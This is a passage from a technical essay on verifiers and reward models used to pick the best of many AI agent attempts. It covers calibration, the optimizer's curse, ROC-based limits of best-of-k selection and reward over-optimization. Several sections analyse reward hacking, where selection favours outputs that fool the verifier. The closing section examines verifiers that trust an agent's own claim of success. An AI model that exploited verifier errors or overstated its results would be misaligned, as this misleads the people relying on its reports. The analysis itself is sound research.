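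In practice, the constants depend on the network's starting weights and on everything else it has learned, so they aren't arbitrary. They may track difficulty to some extent, but nothing in the loss makes them do so. Chen and colleagues also used their verifier with Reflexion, a method in which an agent keeps retrying a task, with notes on its earlier attempts, until the score passes a threshold. They set this threshold separately for different tasks and models. They don't explain why, but a verifier without a fixed zero point would require it.

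### When a score gap measures the odds of success

Preference pairs can still carry information about success if they come from outcome labels. Take two trajectories A and B for the same task, with probabilities of success $p_A$ and $p_B$, and suppose that their outcomes are independent. The chance that only A succeeds is $p_A(1-p_B)$, and the chance that only B succeeds is $p_B(1-p_A)$. Hence

$$P(A \text{ succeeded} \mid \text{exactly one did}) = \frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)}.$$

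Dividing the top and bottom by $(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$ replaces the probabilities with odds, $o = p/(1-p)$, and gives $o_A/(o_A + o_B)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with odds as strengths. The logarithm of the odds is the logit, so

$$P(A \text{ succeeded} \mid \text{exactly one did}) = \sigma\bigl(\operatorname{logit} p_A - \operatorname{logit} p_B\bigr).$$

With $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_B = 0.4$, the probability that only A succeeds is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the probability that only B succeeds is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. When exactly one succeeds, it is therefore A with probability 0.48/0.56 = 0.857. The logits of $p_A$ and $p_B$ are 1.386 and −0.405, their difference is 1.79, and σ(1.79) is also 0.857.

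So if a verifier learned perfectly from pairs of one success and one failure, its score would be the logit of the probability of success plus an unknown constant for the task. The gap between two scores gives the ratio of their odds, here 6 to 1. Many pairs of probabilities have that ratio:

| Task | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Odds of A | Odds of B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.79 |
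| Medium | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.79 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.11 | 0.019 | 1.79 |

A verifier could score A at 2.0 on all three tasks and still have the lowest possible loss. But 2.0 would have to correspond to a probability of 0.8 on one task, 0.5 on another and 0.1 on the third, so a single increasing curve from scores to probabilities can't be right for all three. The developer would need to know how hard each new task is for the policy, and outcome labels on other tasks can at best help predict that.

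The derivation also assumes that the two outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when the same hidden tests judge both attempts. Suppose A fixes everything B fixes and more, so A passes whenever B does. If their pass probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.4, both pass 40% of the time, only A passes 40% of the time, and neither passes 20% of the time. A verifier trained on the pairs where exactly one attempt passes would learn that A always wins, instead of winning with probability 0.857, and the score gap would exaggerate A's advantage.

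ARMAP's pairs are even further from this ideal because the bad trajectory is an edited copy of the good one rather than a second attempt. The score gap therefore measures how easily the verifier can recognize an edit, and only indirectly whether a real attempt succeeded.

### Preferences for style

When people or language models choose the better trajectory, the gap between two scores no longer measures the relative odds of success. Suppose that two patches both pass every test, and judges prefer the shorter one nine times out of ten. The best-fitting score gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the pair had come from outcome labels, that gap would mean that the shorter patch had nine times the odds of success, but here both patches are certain to succeed.

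The meaning of the gap in this case depends on the model's assumptions. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each response has a true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a preference probability of 0.857 means that about 86% of annotators would choose A, whatever their reasons.

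Some developers compare only trajectories with the same outcome, so the preferences cannot depend on success. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model compares such trajectories from software agents. Between two failures it looks for better progress, and between two successes it looks for cleaner behaviour. These comparisons add information that the tests leave out, and they can help train an agent. But a verifier trained only on them would learn nothing directly about which attempts pass. If a developer mixed them with success-failure pairs, one score would combine the chance of success with how clean the behaviour was, and nobody could separate the two afterwards.

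### Score gaps that grow without limit

The loss on a single pair falls as the gap widens, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. Disagreement in the data normally stops the gap from growing. If A-like trajectories beat B-like ones in six pairs out of seven, the loss on the seventh pair becomes large as the gap grows, and the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.79.

If the verifier can order every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair, and doubling them again lowers it further. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the gaps between scores keep growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights limits them. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar problem in a related training method when preferences are deterministic. Their convergence proof assumes that preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and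 they advise comparing responses of fairly similar quality.

A large network can separate its training pairs by memorizing them, just as an over-trained YES/NO verifier can memorize its labels. Edited pairs can also be easy to separate without memorizing, because an edit such as connecting a painting to a kitchen is obviously wrong. Chen and colleagues trained for ten epochs on the ScienceWorld pairs. They don't report calibration, but the score gaps are probably large. A gap of 8 on a new pair implies a 99.97% probability that the higher-scored trajectory is better, and success on easy edits doesn't justify that much confidence when both attempts are plausible.

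### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used only to pick the best response needs only "order consistency", which means that a truly better response always gets a higher score. Any increasing function of the true value meets this condition. Fitting accurate preference probabilities as well may be harder. They compare this to ordinary classification, where people widely use overconfident neural networks because the networks are accurate.

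A verifier that only needs to rank responses can be trained without the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair, labelling the preferred response 1 and the other 0, and training an ordinary classifier on the individual responses. The classifier estimates the probability that a response would be preferred to a random alternative, and its logit serves as the score.

They tested this in more than 12,000 runs on two datasets of chat conversations, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. The new reward models then chose the best of 500 responses. Classification generally did better than the Bradley-Terry loss, and its performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, but the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

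ARMAP points the other way. Chen and colleagues trained a second ScienceWorld verifier to output 1 for good trajectories and 0 for bad ones. The pairwise version won all 16 comparisons, which covered four policies, two ways of using the verifier, and seen and unseen tasks. These are the best-of-k results on seen tasks:

| Policy | Sampling, no selection | Selection, classification | Selection, pairwise |
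|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 53.9 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama 8B | 24.5 | 27.5 | 35.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 19.1 | 24.5 |
| Phi 3.8B | 10.0 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that preference pairs capture finer distinctions. But with Llama 70B, the classification verifier did worse than no selection. A verifier that chooses worse than chance has probably learned something misleading or had a poor training set-up, so the comparison may be weak evidence about classification in general. The pairwise verifier also fell below the sampling baseline with Llama 70B, to 52.1, when the team trained it on a fifth of the data.

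Both sets of results might be right. ARMAP builds its pairs to have a clear winner, which could put them in the low-noise range where Sun and colleagues also found the Bradley-Terry loss ahead. Hosseini and colleagues likewise got better selection from training on pairs. For ranking attempts at the same task with reliable labels, the evidence tends to favour pairs, but it is thin because Sun and colleagues used small models on top of fixed text representations, and neither their study nor ARMAP covers software repair.

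Splitting the pairs into single trajectories doesn't restore the missing probabilities either. With one good and one bad trajectory for each task, every task has a success rate of one half in the training data, however hard it is. The Bayes correction for a balanced training set would need a separate base rate for each task.

Comparing responses to different prompts would link the tasks' zero points, leaving one unknown constant for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons also improved selection, mostly where responses to the same prompt were too similar for annotators to tell apart. For agents, these comparisons have the same problem as pooled AUC, because a verifier can order many cross-task pairs correctly just by recognizing which task is easier.

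### Reading two candidates at once

An ARMAP verifier is trained on pairs but scores one trajectory at a time. Other verifiers score two candidates together. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model rates two solutions from 1 to 10 in a single prompt. A Swiss-style tournament then matches solutions with similar running scores and gives more weight to wins by a wide margin. The solution with the best weighted record wins.

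On SWE-bench Lite, with eight patches per task from Gemini 2.5 Flash, taking the first patch solved 26.3% of tasks. Having the same model rate each patch separately raised this to 28.3%, and having it compare patches in pairs raised it to 33.3%. The model had no special training and received only the issue and the patches, not the trajectories.

Singh and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write solutions and to compare them. On LiveCodeBench-v5 programming problems, it reached 53.9% with 16 candidates, compared with 47.4% for a model trained the same way to rate solutions one at a time.

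They attribute the advantage to calibration and say that separate ratings suffer "calibration collapse". Their examples show only that separate ratings can fail to distinguish candidates. On one problem, the model gave 12 of 16 solutions the top rating of 10, including one that was too slow to pass. A score computed from token probabilities, like SWE-Gym's, already avoids most such ties, so some of the advantage over written ratings may not carry over to trained verifiers with continuous scores.

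The training reward works against calibration. The verifier's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, earns a reward only if it is within 0.2 of the true label, and closer ratings earn more. If a solution has a 70% chance of being correct, a rating of 1 earns 0.7 on average and a rating of 0.8 earns 0.56, but the calibrated rating of 0.7 earns nothing. Singh and colleagues chose this rule because the verifier otherwise learned to rate everything 0.5. The rule pushes ratings toward 0 or 1, so people can't read them as probabilities.

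*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward closer to the log loss for a verifier that also reads two solutions at once. The verifier's ratings from 0 to 10 are converted to probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 before the reward is computed. The best rating for a solution with a 70% chance of being correct is then 7.5, and the best rating for any solution above 90% is 10, so the verifier has an incentive to give nearly honest ratings. The paper's evidence of calibration is that the ratings of right and wrong answers moved further apart and varied less, but an overconfident verifier can show the same pattern.

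Both teams train on an outcome label for each solution, even though the model receives solutions in pairs. Their ratings therefore don't have the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry score. This lets Garg and colleagues generate more answers only when the verifier rates both of the first two as wrong, which a model that had learned only which of two answers is better could not detect.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* also compares trajectories in pairs, but without training, and describes its finer rating scale as better calibrated. It bases this on the average score gap between right and wrong trajectories divided by its spread, which rose from 0.775 to 0.799. Multiplying every score by ten would leave that ratio unchanged, so it can't measure calibration. The method also puts scores between 0 and 1 into the Bradley-Terry formula. This limits the gap to 1, so the stated preference probability can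 never exceed 0.73, even when one trajectory is clearly better.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested how far repeated comparison can go. They had two open models judge 128 of their own solutions to each mathematics, programming or puzzle problem. Judging solutions together produced fewer ranking errors than judging them separately, although on the programming problems all the methods peaked at similar accuracy. The team then split the errors into two parts. If the model ranks a wrong solution above a right one with probability $p$, then

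$$p = p^2 + p(1-p),$$

where $p^2$ is the squared bias and $p(1-p)$ is the variance between repeated judgments. Averaging more judgments reduced the variance, but the bias levelled off. Even the team's own method, which scores random groups of four, stayed an average of 14.3 percentage points below Pass@128. By their estimate, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as the number of judgments grows. The errors that remain are mostly pairs in which the model consistently prefers the wrong solution, and asking it again produces the same answer.

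## Why choosing the highest score favours the verifier's mistakes

If a verifier consistently ranks a particular wrong solution above the right ones, the mistake affects the choice only when that solution is among the candidates. Each extra attempt makes this more likely. An attempt can have the highest score because it is good or because the verifier overrates it, and a larger pool contains more attempts of both kinds. Whether the extra successes outweigh the extra overrated failures depends on the few attempts at the top of the ranking, which have little effect on averages such as ECE and AUC.

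### Calibration before and after selection

Suppose the policy always solves half of all tasks and never solves the other half. A verifier scores each trajectory either 0.8 or 0.2. It gives a success 0.8 with probability 0.8 and a failure 0.2 with probability 0.8, and its errors on different attempts are independent.

A verifier scores 1,000 trajectories, of which 500 succeed. It gives 0.8 to 400 of the successes and 100 of the failures, and 0.2 to the rest. ECE is zero because 80% of the trajectories that score 0.8 succeed, as do 20% of those that score 0.2.

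Now let the policy make eight attempts at each task. On an easy task, the winner scores 0.8 unless all eight attempts get 0.2, which has a probability of $0.2^8$, or about three in a million. On a hard task, the winner scores 0.8 unless the verifier is right about all eight failures. That has a probability of $0.8^8 = 0.168$, so 83.2% of hard tasks have a winner with a score of 0.8. Easy and hard tasks are equally common, so the success rate among winners that score 0.8 is

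$$\frac{1-0.2^k}{(1-0.2^k)+(1-0.8^k)} = \frac{1.000}{1.000+0.832} = 0.546 \quad \text{at } k=8.$$

| Attempts per task (k) | Hard tasks whose winner scores 0.8 | Success rate among winners that score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 4 | 59% | 63% |
| 8 | 83% | 55% |
| 16 | 97% | 51% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 50% |

ECE over all trajectories stays at zero, but over the winners alone it rises from zero at k = 1 to 0.25 at k = 8 and 0.30 at k = 32.

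Selection loses no successes here. Best@k is 50% for every k, the same as Pass@k, because choosing a different attempt could not change the outcome. But if someone submits every winner that scores 0.8 and expects one in five to fail, about half will fail.

The verifier is calibrated across tasks but not within them, since on a hard task every attempt that scores 0.8 fails. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, a winner that scored 0.8 would succeed 80% of the time at any k, because the other attempts' scores would carry no information about it. Real tasks fall between these extremes. In general, the scores stay accurate after selection only if they are accurate within each task, which a reliability diagram pooled over tasks doesn't test.

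A user who looks only at the winner's score ignores the losing attempts' scores, which help show whether the winner's score is a mistake. In this example, each score of 0.8 multiplies the odds that the task is easy by four, and each 0.2 divides them by four. If one attempt scores 0.8 and the other seven score 0.2, the odds are 4 to 4⁷, or 1 to 4,096, so the high score is almost certainly a mistake.

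Developers can instead recalibrate on winners, by running best-of-k selection on tasks with known outcomes and comparing the winners' scores with their success rate. At k = 32 this would assign 0.5 to practically every winner in the example, which is accurate but no longer helps separate solved tasks from unsolved ones. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) found a similar drawback with verifiers of step-by-step reasoning, using a score threshold meant to limit the error rate among accepted answers. A threshold set on unselected answers carried no guarantee for best-of-n winners. Setting it on winners restored the guarantee, but at n = 32 the verifier then accepted on average 0.5% of answers or fewer in three of the four main settings. The uncorrected threshold did little visible damage in those experiments, mostly because runs that used it usually accepted no answers either.

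### The optimizer's curse

This is a case of a more general problem in decision analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are each worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 but gets zero. That average rises to 1.42 with eight options, 1.77 with 16 and 2.07 with 32.

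The curse weakens when one option is clearly better. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, if the true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. An error in the original simulation had made the disappointment look much smaller, at 0.22 and 0.05. The inflation is therefore worst when an agent's attempts are all about equally good, such as when they all fail, and the differences between their scores are pure error.

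A threshold can produce the same bias with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by an amount *e*, measured with a zero-mean error whose standard deviation is also *e*. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement overstates its effect by 1.53*e* on average.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods before choosing, which typically means pulling each one toward what was plausible beforehand. A verifier trained with log loss already does something similar for a single attempt. In the example with easy and hard tasks, 0.8 is the correct probability for an attempt considered alone, but it is wrong for the highest-scored of eight because the verifier's score doesn't account for the other seven.

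### One overrated failure in a hundred

Selection can also pick a wrong attempt when the policy has produced a correct one. Suppose that 1% of wrong attempts score higher than every correct one. The chance that $w$ wrong attempts include at least one of these is $1-0.99^w$, which is 4% for four wrong attempts, 15% for 16 and 47% for 64.

To get a full curve, assume that the policy succeeds on 20% of its attempts and that the verifier ranks everything else perfectly. An attempt is then an overrated failure with probability 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The chance that k attempts include none is $0.992^k$. From this one has to subtract $0.792^k$, the chance that all the attempts are ordinary failures, which gives

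$$\text{Best@}k = 0.992^k - 0.792^k.$$

| k | Pass@k | Best@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 57% |
| 8 | 83% | 78% |
| 16 | 97% | 86% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 64 | 100% | 60% |

The best number of attempts is 15. Up to that point, adding attempts helps more by making a success more likely to be in the pool than it hurts by making an overrated failure more likely. Beyond 15, nearly every task already has a success in the pool, so more attempts mostly increase the risk of choosing an overrated failure.

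This verifier would look excellent in an ordinary evaluation. Its AUC is 0.99, and if its other scores are calibrated, the overrated failures raise ECE by at most 0.008. A developer who labelled 100 failures would have a 37% chance of finding no overrated ones.

Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the decline they saw beyond 400 candidates had the same cause, with the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" outweighing the benefits of searching. These solutions came from ordinary sampling, not from a deliberate attempt to fool the verifier. They probably made up much less than 1% of wrong solutions on most problems, because otherwise a pool of several hundred wrong solutions would nearly always have contained one. Shum and colleagues later saw a decline as the number of candidates (k) increased when software-agent verifiers had been trained on little data.

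### Unfamiliar attempts

A verifier can overrate some failures even if it doesn't score failures too high in general. For example, two groups of wrong attempts might both have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 on an open-ended scale. The first kind is common in the verifier's training data, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The second kind is rare in that data, so its scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

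A score of 2 is four standard deviations above the mean for familiar wrong attempts, and about 0.003% of them exceed it. For unfamiliar wrong attempts, it is two standard deviations above the mean, and 2.3% exceed it. An unfamiliar wrong attempt is therefore about 700 times as likely as a familiar one to score above 2. This ratio rises with the score, from 7 at a score of 1 to more than a million at a score of 3. Even if only one wrong attempt in 20 is unfamiliar, unfamiliar attempts make up 97% of the wrong attempts that score above 2.

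The verifier underrates unfamiliar attempts as often as it overrates them, so it has no average bias in their favour. But the overrated attempts win, and underrating others doesn't offset this because they would lose anyway. Distribution shift can thus reduce Best@k without changing the average score of any group. This could partly explain why SWE-Gym's verifier selected so poorly when Pan and colleagues trained it only on other agents' trajectories, although they did not measure the spread of its scores.

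*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case outside machine-generated text, in which a model predicts the outcomes of different treatments. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data, but those data are sparse around the treatment it ranks highest. For that treatment, it can predict at least half the maximum possible outcome when the real outcome is zero.

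Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one. Let correct answers have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, with both distributions normal. The highest of n such scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The mean matters most when n is small, but the second term keeps growing, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, the two maxima are equal at about

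$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5 and 1.0, this gives $e^2$, or about 7 candidates. Doubling the gap between the means raises it to $e^8$, or about 3,000. Yano and colleagues make clear that the formula is only a rough guide. In the first case, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the expected maxima cross at about 55 candidates in total. Still, a moderate improvement in the verifier can move the crossing from a number of candidates that people use to one that is too large to be practical.

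In a simulation in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), 1% of all candidates were unsafe answers that a safety filter wrongly accepted. Their scores had a heavier upper tail than those of safe answers. They made up 2.3% of selected answers when there was one candidate to choose from and 99.96% when there were 8,192.

Tests of real reward models provide some evidence of this. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had four reward models score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one of the models, Tulu, received only the answer, its accuracy peaked at four candidates and fell by 6.0 percentage points by 256. There was no statistically reliable decline when the team included the question, or when they masked it but kept the usual layout of question and answer. The masked version gave Tulu no more information about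 the problem than the answer alone did, so the unusual input format seems the likelier cause of the decline.

### The limit of large k

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows which part of a verifier's ranking matters at large k. For a cut-off score $t$ on attempts at one task, the false positive rate $F$ is the share of failures that score above $t$, and the true positive rate $T$ is the share of successes that do. As $t$ moves from the highest score to the lowest, the point $(F, T)$ traces the ROC curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The area under the curve is the AUC. The highest-scoring attempts determine the curve's shape near the origin.

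Lowering the cut-off slightly lets in a few more failures and a few more successes. The slope of the curve is the additional share of successes divided by the additional share of failures, so it measures how much more common scores near $t$ are among successes than among failures. By Bayes' rule, an attempt with that score has odds of success of

$$\text{slope} \times \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the policy's base rate on the task.

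Attempts at the same task are independent draws, so once an attempt's score is known, the fact that it won adds nothing about whether it succeeded. As k grows, the winning score moves toward the top of the scale and the slope there approaches $m$, the slope at the origin. The odds therefore approach $mp/(1-p)$. Converting odds to a probability gives

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\text{Best@}k = \frac{pm}{pm+1-p}.$$

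*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for curves that are smooth near the origin. If some successes outscore every failure, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 1.

| Slope at the origin (m) | Limit, base rate 5% | Limit, base rate 20% | Limit, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 20 | 51% | 83% | 95% |

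A slope of 1 means that the highest scores are equally common among successes and failures, so choosing the highest score is no better than choosing at random. Even a slope as high as 20 leaves the user with about a 50% chance of success on a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, however many attempts the policy makes.

AUC doesn't determine this limit. For the verifier with 1% overrated failures, $T$ stays at zero until $F$ reaches 0.01, so $m$ is zero and Best@k falls toward zero as $k$ grows, despite an AUC of 0.99. A verifier that ranks a random tenth of successes above everything else and orders the remaining attempts at random has an AUC of only 0.55. At a base rate of 20%, its Best@k is 31% at k = 8, 57% at 32, 78% at 64 and 99.5% at 256. At the same values of k, the verifier with an AUC of 0.99 has a Best@k of 78%, 77%, 60% and 13%. Someone who compared the two at k = 8 would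 therefore choose the worse verifier for k = 64.

Dorner and colleagues also give an exact formula for any k of at least 2:

$$\text{Best@}k = 1-(1-p)\,k\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{k-1}\,dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F)+p\bigl(1-T(F)\bigr).$$

The term after the minus sign is the probability that a failure gets the highest score. Any of the k attempts could be that failure, and each attempt fails with probability $1-p$. The function $\psi(F)$ is the probability that another attempt scores below the failure, and all $k-1 $ other attempts must do so. When k is small, the whole curve contributes to the integral. When k is large, $\psi^{k-1}$ is close to zero except near the origin, so only that part of the curve contributes much.

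At k = 2, the formula depends only on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and the gain over a single attempt is $p(1-p)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$. If p is known, this gain can be used to calculate the AUC, but the curve's slope at the origin could still have almost any value. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any verifier whose success rate has a limit below 100%, other verifiers can match that success rate as closely as desired over any finite range of k and then approach either 0% or 100%. If higher scores never mean a lower chance of success, the success rate cannot fall to 0%, but it could still either level off or approach 100%.

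In a test of the theory, ROC curves measured from 1,000 sampled answers to each of a few grade-school mathematics questions accurately predicted the success of best-of-N selection. On one question, several verifiers performed almost identically with up to three candidates and then diverged. Over the full test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters selected equally well with few candidates and differed only with more. The proofs apply to one question at a time, but a benchmark's Best@k averages over tasks with different base rates and ROC curves, which makes extrapolation even less certain.

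### Measured over-optimization

When selecting for a higher score lowers true quality, researchers call it over-optimization or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using chat-style prompts and GPT-3 models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it. They trained smaller verifiers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then selected answers by the smaller verifiers' scores and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

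The gold score rose at first and then fell. It followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the policy's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the damage from over-optimization. The team chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at up to n = 60,000.

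The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. But $d$ grows slowly, from 1.1 with eight candidates to 1.9 with 100 and 3.2 with 60,000. If the peak were at 100 candidates, the entire gain would be lost only at about five million candidates. Over-optimization by best-of-n selection can therefore be gradual, unlike the steep fall in the example with overrated failures.

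Larger verifiers and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, verifiers of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, so the stronger policy did not exploit the verifier's errors sooner. These results hold only relative to the gold model, which is itself an imperfect judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their own scaling law, which includes the effect of the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

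*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what a verifier's average error guarantees about the winner's score. Suppose the verifier's mean squared error over the policy's ordinary answers is $\varepsilon^2$. Selecting from N candidates makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as in a single draw, so the mean squared error among winners is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. The winner's score is then wrong by at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ on average. In the example with overrated failures, suppose the verifier scores those failures at 1 and gets everything else exactly right. Its mean squared error is 0.008, so the bound at N = 64 is 0.72, while the actual average error is 0.40.

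Their bound on the total loss has this term, which grows with N, and another that shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good answer. They construct cases in which the loss grows like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so a tighter proof could not remove the growing term. These are worst cases, and a verifier with the same average error may do much better if its errors are spread evenly.

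In this analysis, best-of-N selection works well on pass-or-fail tasks. The chance that the pool contains no correct answer falls exponentially with N, so a user who knows roughly how often the policy succeeds can stop sampling before the term that grows with N becomes large. With N chosen this way, best-of-N comes close to the best guarantee any method could achieve. It can fall further short when quality is a matter of degree and excellent answers are very rare, and Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious selection rule for such cases.

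The experiments fit the idea that the verifier's quality determines whether selection raises or lowers accuracy. The small model Phi-3-Mini, used as the policy, generated 8,192 candidates for each grade-school mathematics problem. Selecting among them with the weakest of four reward models, which had 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with unselected answers. Selecting with the other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. On harder mathematics problems, even the weakest reward model did not lower accuracy.

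### When more candidates are safe

Errors in the scores don't by themselves make selection pick worse attempts. Gao and colleagues show that if each score is the attempt's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, expected quality rises steadily with the score. If quality and error have equal variance, each additional point of score adds half a point of expected quality. The highest score overstates its attempt's quality, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but that attempt is still the best choice. Because gold scores fell in their experiments, they conclude that this kind of error can't fully explain the drop.

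The effect of adding candidates depends on how heavy the tails of the verifier's error distribution are. Gui and colleagues analyse independent errors when quality has an upper limit, as it does when an attempt either passes or fails. With normally distributed errors, which have thin tails, the selected candidate's quality approaches that limit as k grows. With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, it levels off below the limit. With even heavier tails, an extreme score almost always results from an extreme error, and the success rate eventually returns to the base rate. In simulations of up to 512 candidates, the heaviest-tailed errors all produced declines. A distribution with only slightly heavy tails did not, because its decline would have started at a larger number of candidates.

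Choosing the highest score can end up worse than choosing at random if the verifier's errors are larger for failed attempts, as in the example of unfamiliar attempts. This can happen even when the errors have thin tails, as normal errors do. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations where selection got worse, the verifier still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Small pools are fairly safe because selection from k candidates depends mainly on the top 1/k of the scores. With eight attempts, that is the top eighth, where a defect affecting one failure in a hundred seldom matters. The verifier that overrates some failures picks one of those failures on only 6% of tasks at k = 8. SWE-Gym's results were still improving at 16 attempts. However, small pools protect the success rate more than the scores' calibration. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the success rate among winners that scored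 0.8 had already dropped to 63% at k = 4.

Choosing the highest-scoring of k attempts is safe at any k if the verifier is accurate among its very highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that Best@k on a task never falls as k increases if the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. This condition requires attempts with higher scores to be at least as likely to succeed as attempts with lower ones.

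Real declines may be uncommon at the pool sizes people use. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 answers per question, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Reliable declines were rare, but all of them were in code generation, the field closest to software repair. Those answers were short programs rather than agent trajectories, so the rate for software agents could be higher or lower. A curve that is still rising at 32 attempts could also decline by 64, because a failure too rare to appear in the smaller pool may well appear in the larger one.

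## R2E-Gym: when the verifier believes the agent's own account

A verifier may give a failed trajectory a high score because the agent says it succeeded. Software agents often finish by writing that they have fixed the bug. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined how much a verifier depends on this text. They also combined the verifier with tests, whose results depend on the patch, not the agent's description of it.

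### Two verifiers, 26 attempts

R2E-Gym is a collection of more than 8,100 programming tasks. Jain and colleagues built the tasks from commits and had a language model write a bug report for each one, whereas SWE-Gym used issues written by people. They trained on 4,578 tasks from 10 projects that don't appear in SWE-bench. Their agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model fine-tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful trajectories, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task.

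The trained verifier has 14 billion parameters and reads the task, the trajectory and the final patch. Its training follows SWE-Gym's YES/NO recipe, using LoRA on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. Some came from Claude and some from the agent that the verifier would later judge.

The second verifier is execution-based. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, the testing agent, explores the code and writes a script of ten tests that should show whether a patch fixes the bug. A patch's score is the number of these tests it passes, but the score is zero if the patch passes fewer of the project's existing tests, called regression tests, than the best candidate does.

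With 26 attempts per task, the agent produced at least one passing patch on 64.4% of the 500 tasks. Best@26 was 42.8% for the trained verifier and 43.7% for the tests, and both curves flattened early. The trained verifier chose a failing patch on 108 tasks where a passing one was available, and closed 28% of the gap between a single attempt and the Pass@26 ceiling. SWE-Gym's verifier closed about half of its gap, though with a weaker agent and only 16 attempts per task. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reused R2E-Gym's verifier with newer agents and concluded that open verifiers still can't separate good attempts from bad ones well enough to approach Pass@k.

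### What the agent's text adds

Jain and colleagues trained more verifiers on reduced inputs. Accuracy is the share of trajectories for which the verifier correctly answers YES or NO.

| Verifier's input | Accuracy | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

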